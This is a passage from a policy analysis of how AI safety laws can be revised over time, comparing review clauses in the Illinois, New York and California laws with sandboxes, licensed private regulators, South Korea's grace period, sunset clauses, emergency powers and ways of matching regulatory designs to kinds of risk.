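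The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses almost the same words as New York's law ("recommended updates to this Act, if any"). But the first report is not due until January 2029, and the act gives officials no general rulemaking power. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay before audits begin allows about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

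New York and Illinois can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, though New York can do so only for incident reports. New York must withdraw that acceptance if the federal rule stops being equivalent. This arrangement could let developers follow one set of rules while the state keeps its own standard.

Even specialists can lose track of frequent changes. New York replaced the text of its law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In July, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, told clients of the law firm Skadden that New York's law covered only models that cost over $100 million in computing and defined a catastrophe as harm to 100 people. The March text has no cost test and sets the threshold at 50 people.

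If any of the three reviews fails, it will most likely be because legislators ignore it. Congress once used a stronger procedure to close military bases, in which a commission's list took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list. A state could use the same procedure to change a compute threshold, but a poorly chosen or captured commission would then do more damage.

### Regulatory sandboxes

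A sandbox lets a firm and a regulator work out what an unclear rule requires while the product has few users. A firm that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not risk a fine under the AI Act, though it remains liable for harm to others. Your AI Reference reports that the 2026 amendments moved the deadline for national sandboxes to 2 August 2027. Some may therefore open only four months before the duties on hiring software begin.

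Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, argue that some legal uncertainty is necessary for regulators to learn. In their account, a broad law pushes firms to try different ways of complying. Regulators, standards bodies and advisers collect the results and pass them to the Commission, which can then adjust the rules. If lawmakers fix every technical detail too early, firms have nothing left to try. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues still regard legal certainty as the long-term aim.

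This is a theoretical argument, and it leaves open who should bear the losses from learning. A vendor that misreads a vague duty may lose a product, while later vendors benefit from the lesson. Sandboxes are attractive partly because they limit such losses. In a sandbox, a few firms work under the unclear rule with an official to consult and protection from fines, and the regulator can publish what it learns.

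The best measurements of how sandboxes affect firms come from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox for financial technology in 2016. In a study for the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering it than firms that did not enter. They also became 50% more likely to raise any capital. The authority picks promising firms, which could explain part of the difference, but the result held when the researchers compared early entrants with later ones.

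Cornelli and colleagues attribute the increase partly to lower regulatory costs or uncertainty and partly to investors learning more about the firms. Investors might also treat admission as a seal of approval. The study measured money raised, so it cannot show whether customers were safer or whether the authority wrote better rules as a result.

Small trials can also miss rare failures. If a product causes serious harm once in 10,000 uses, a trial of 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of missing it. A sandbox is a reasonable way to check whether a hiring tool treats older applicants fairly, but a clean result is weak evidence that a frontier model will not cause a catastrophe.

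### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose leaving the details of AI regulation to private companies. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators could update their tests as quickly as the technology changed, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcomes.

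AI companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess their securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later collapsed. Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled the AI proposal and found that paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire, because companies adapt to how hard the regulators look. They recommend paying regulators routinely and withholding the money when the regulators miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. The government would still have to find out what the regulators missed, which is hard when the harm is a rare disaster.

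California considered a version of this idea. As introduced in February 2025, SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private bodies for renewable three-year terms to write AI safety standards, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*. These bodies would also have certified AI models, which might have protected developers in lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a later version, in which a state commission would have set the standards and reviewed them at least once a year.

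Governor Newsom signed a much weaker act on 9 September 2026. The version in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) creates no commission and offers no protection from liability. By 2028 a state agency must decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a suitable audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors.

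California has thus provided for the official recognition of private assessors without requiring developers to hire one, while Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor but does not provide for official recognition. Neither state sets an outcome that the assessors must achieve. The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has complied with the act, including its duty to follow its own safety policy, so a developer with a weak policy could pass. California's criteria for assessors are due on 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audits begin, which is too late to help developers choose their first auditor.

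Both states forbid making an auditor's pay depend on the audit's result, and Illinois bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor in both states. An experiment by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this matters a lot. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories polluted less.

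### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when they use generative AI, and they have further duties for "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care and hiring. The government announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year and would investigate only serious cases, such as deaths or human rights violations.

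The EU postponed the duties, whereas South Korea postponed only the penalties. South Korean officials can therefore see how companies interpret the law and publish guidance before penalizing anyone for a mistake. A careful company can also start complying and ask for help if it gets stuck.

The grace period is a small concession because the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. A large company that would ignore the law during the grace period might well ignore it afterwards. The grace period is also a government policy with no fixed end date, and like the Colorado attorney general's promise of lenient enforcement, it depends on officials' continued restraint.

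### How the designs compare

| Design | What is fixed | What can change | Who decides | Evidence that counts | Notice to firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | The product's purpose and the agreed tests | The product | The company, within the plan | Results of the agreed tests | None needed |
| AI Act's delegated powers | The duties and the areas on the high-risk list | Listed uses and the compute threshold | The Commission, subject to a veto | Broad criteria, with no set amount | Usually three to six months |
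| Yearly state reviews | The main definitions and duties, until the legislature acts | Three definitions in California, anything in New York and Illinois | The legislature | Criteria in California, none in the other two | Whatever the legislature allows |
| Financial sandbox | The terms of each trial | How the rules apply to the firm during the trial | The regulator | Results of the trial | Agreed for each trial |
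| Licensed private regulators, as proposed | The required outcomes | Detailed rules and tests | Private regulators, which can lose their licence | Measured outcomes | Up to each regulator |
| South Korea's grace period | The duties and their start date | When fines begin | The government | None specified | At least a year without fines |

Only the FDA's plan specifies in advance how strong the evidence must be. It can do this because doctors can agree on whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Without a comparable test, a law can still specify who must respond to new evidence and how quickly, but most of these designs set no deadline.

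### Notice and protection for past investments

A law can guarantee a minimum period between the final text of a rule and the first day it applies. This helps most if the period starts when the technical details, such as Colorado's rules on explanations, are final. The best objection is that a dangerous ability can spread within weeks. Kolt and colleagues note that the harm from delay can multiply, while the burden of acting early only adds up. If the number of victims doubles every month, it grows 64-fold during a six-month notice period. A long guarantee therefore suits duties that address slow harms and take a long time to prepare for.

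Protection for past investments lets firms keep using what they bought under the old rule. This removes much of their reason to delay investing, but it can preserve the worst products. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set emission standards for new power stations and exempted existing ones, which gave owners a reason to keep old, dirty plants running for decades. The AI Act's exemption for unchanged systems has the same flaw, because it has no general end date.

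A short exemption from the strict rule may be enough to make a firm invest at once. The €10 million tool in the example returned €16 million under the light rule and €6 million under the strict one. Suppose the tool lasts five years and earns the same amount each year, so the strict rule costs the firm €2 million a year. The firm would buy at once if its worst possible return were about €9.5 million, and guaranteeing the light rule for the first 21 months would raise it to that level. A permanent exemption would leave the public under the light rule for more than three further years, even though the firm would have bought the tool with the shorter guarantee.

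### Expiry dates and emergency powers

A sunset clause makes legislators decide whether to renew a rule, which is useful when they have to act before they know much. Time-limited preemption of state AI laws works this way. But legislators may renew the rule without reviewing it, or use the deadline as leverage in an unrelated dispute. An approaching expiry date also creates uncertainty for firms. An American tax credit for wind power lapsed several times around 2000, and new installations fell by between 73% and 93% in the years after each lapse. The falls were partly due to developers rushing to finish projects before the deadline, and losing a subsidy would reduce investment even if everyone had expected it.

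Under Article 97, the Commission keeps its powers after the five-year term unless someone objects. This is less disruptive than automatic expiry but makes the review easier to skip. Automatic expiry suits exceptional powers and exemptions better than the basic duties that firms build their compliance around.

Emergency powers let officials act before they have finished gathering evidence. The Commission can already require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The California committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of advanced models and for a power to block or reverse their release.

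American drug law offers a way to limit such a power. If a new drug poses an imminent hazard, officials can control it on thirty days' notice, but the order expires after two years unless they extend it for a third year. But temporary measures tend to last. In 2018, officials used this power to control a whole class of substances related to fentanyl, and Congress repeatedly extended the order before making it permanent in 2025. An AI company would have good reason to doubt that an emergency order would end, although a law can at least require officials to publish their evidence and make a new decision for each extension.

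### Triggers and the people who review them

A published trigger gives firms the clearest warning of change, but they can change their behaviour to avoid meeting it. In France, where many employment duties begin at 50 workers, an unusually large number of firms have 49. A developer could similarly stop training just short of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and let the model use more computation when it answers. The state laws on frontier developers close one loophole by counting later fine-tuning towards the total.

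Triggers are harder to game if someone other than the firm measures them and if several different events can set them off. It also helps if a trigger starts a review with a deadline, so that a misleading number doesn't change the law by itself. This gives discretion back to officials, which firms may dislike, but firms still know when a decision is coming. The optimal quotas in economic models are similar in that they change only when the regulator's own evidence changes.

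The reviewers may be captured by the industry they assess. California's SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Excluding the engineers would remove much of the available expertise. Competitors may also expose one another's weak arguments, though they share an interest in light rules. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that safeguards should focus on who appoints and pays the reviewers, and on whether anyone repeats their work. A levy on developers could fund the reviews and any repeat checks, since New York and Illinois already charge developers the cost of administering their laws.

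### Rules that are easier to tighten than to loosen

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. The decision binds every member without a new treaty, whereas adding a chemical requires a formal amendment that countries have to ratify. Expert panels report at least every four years, and members have repeatedly used the faster procedure to bring deadlines forward. Manufacturers know which chemicals could be phased out sooner, so they have a reason to look for substitutes early.

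The best objection to a rule that can only get stricter is that it cannot be relaxed if the harm proves mild. In the earlier two-period example, the whole gain from revision came from relaxing the rule in that case. Firms that expect such a rule to be permanent will also fight harder against the first version, so the legislature may pass a weaker rule or none.

Making a rule somewhat harder to loosen than to tighten would counteract the pressure behind most of the recent AI revisions, which loosened rules without evidence that the risk had fallen. Article 7 of the AI Act does this sensibly, because the Commission can remove a use from the high-risk list if it has good evidence that the use is safe. The EU's legislators can still bypass that test by amending the Act, as they did in 2026.

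### Matching designs to kinds of risk

The best combination depends on how quickly harm can spread compared with how quickly officials can act, and on whether anyone can undo the harm. In the table, "reversible" means officials can stop the harm and correct most of its effects, even if some victims never fully recover.

| Kind of risk | Example | Suitable design | Notice and past investments | Direction of change | Most likely failure |
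|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and reversible | A hiring tool that marks down older applicants | Lasting duties in a statute, scheduled reviews and sandboxes | About a year's notice, and protection for existing tools that ends on a set date | Equally easy both ways | Nobody acts on the reviews |
| Fast and reversible | A new form of AI-assisted fraud, or a faulty update to medical software | Delegated powers, emergency orders that expire, and change plans that let a company restore the old version | Weeks or a few months, with little protection for products that cause the harm | Easy to tighten for a limited time, with a fresh decision before any extension | Temporary orders become permanent without new evidence |
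| Irreversible | Releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons, which others can then copy | Independent testing before release, and limits that rise only on evidence the regulator has checked | Advance notice of the tests, but no protection from a safety order | Easier to tighten than to loosen | The regulator relies on evidence from developers, or keeps the limits too strict after the risk has fallen |
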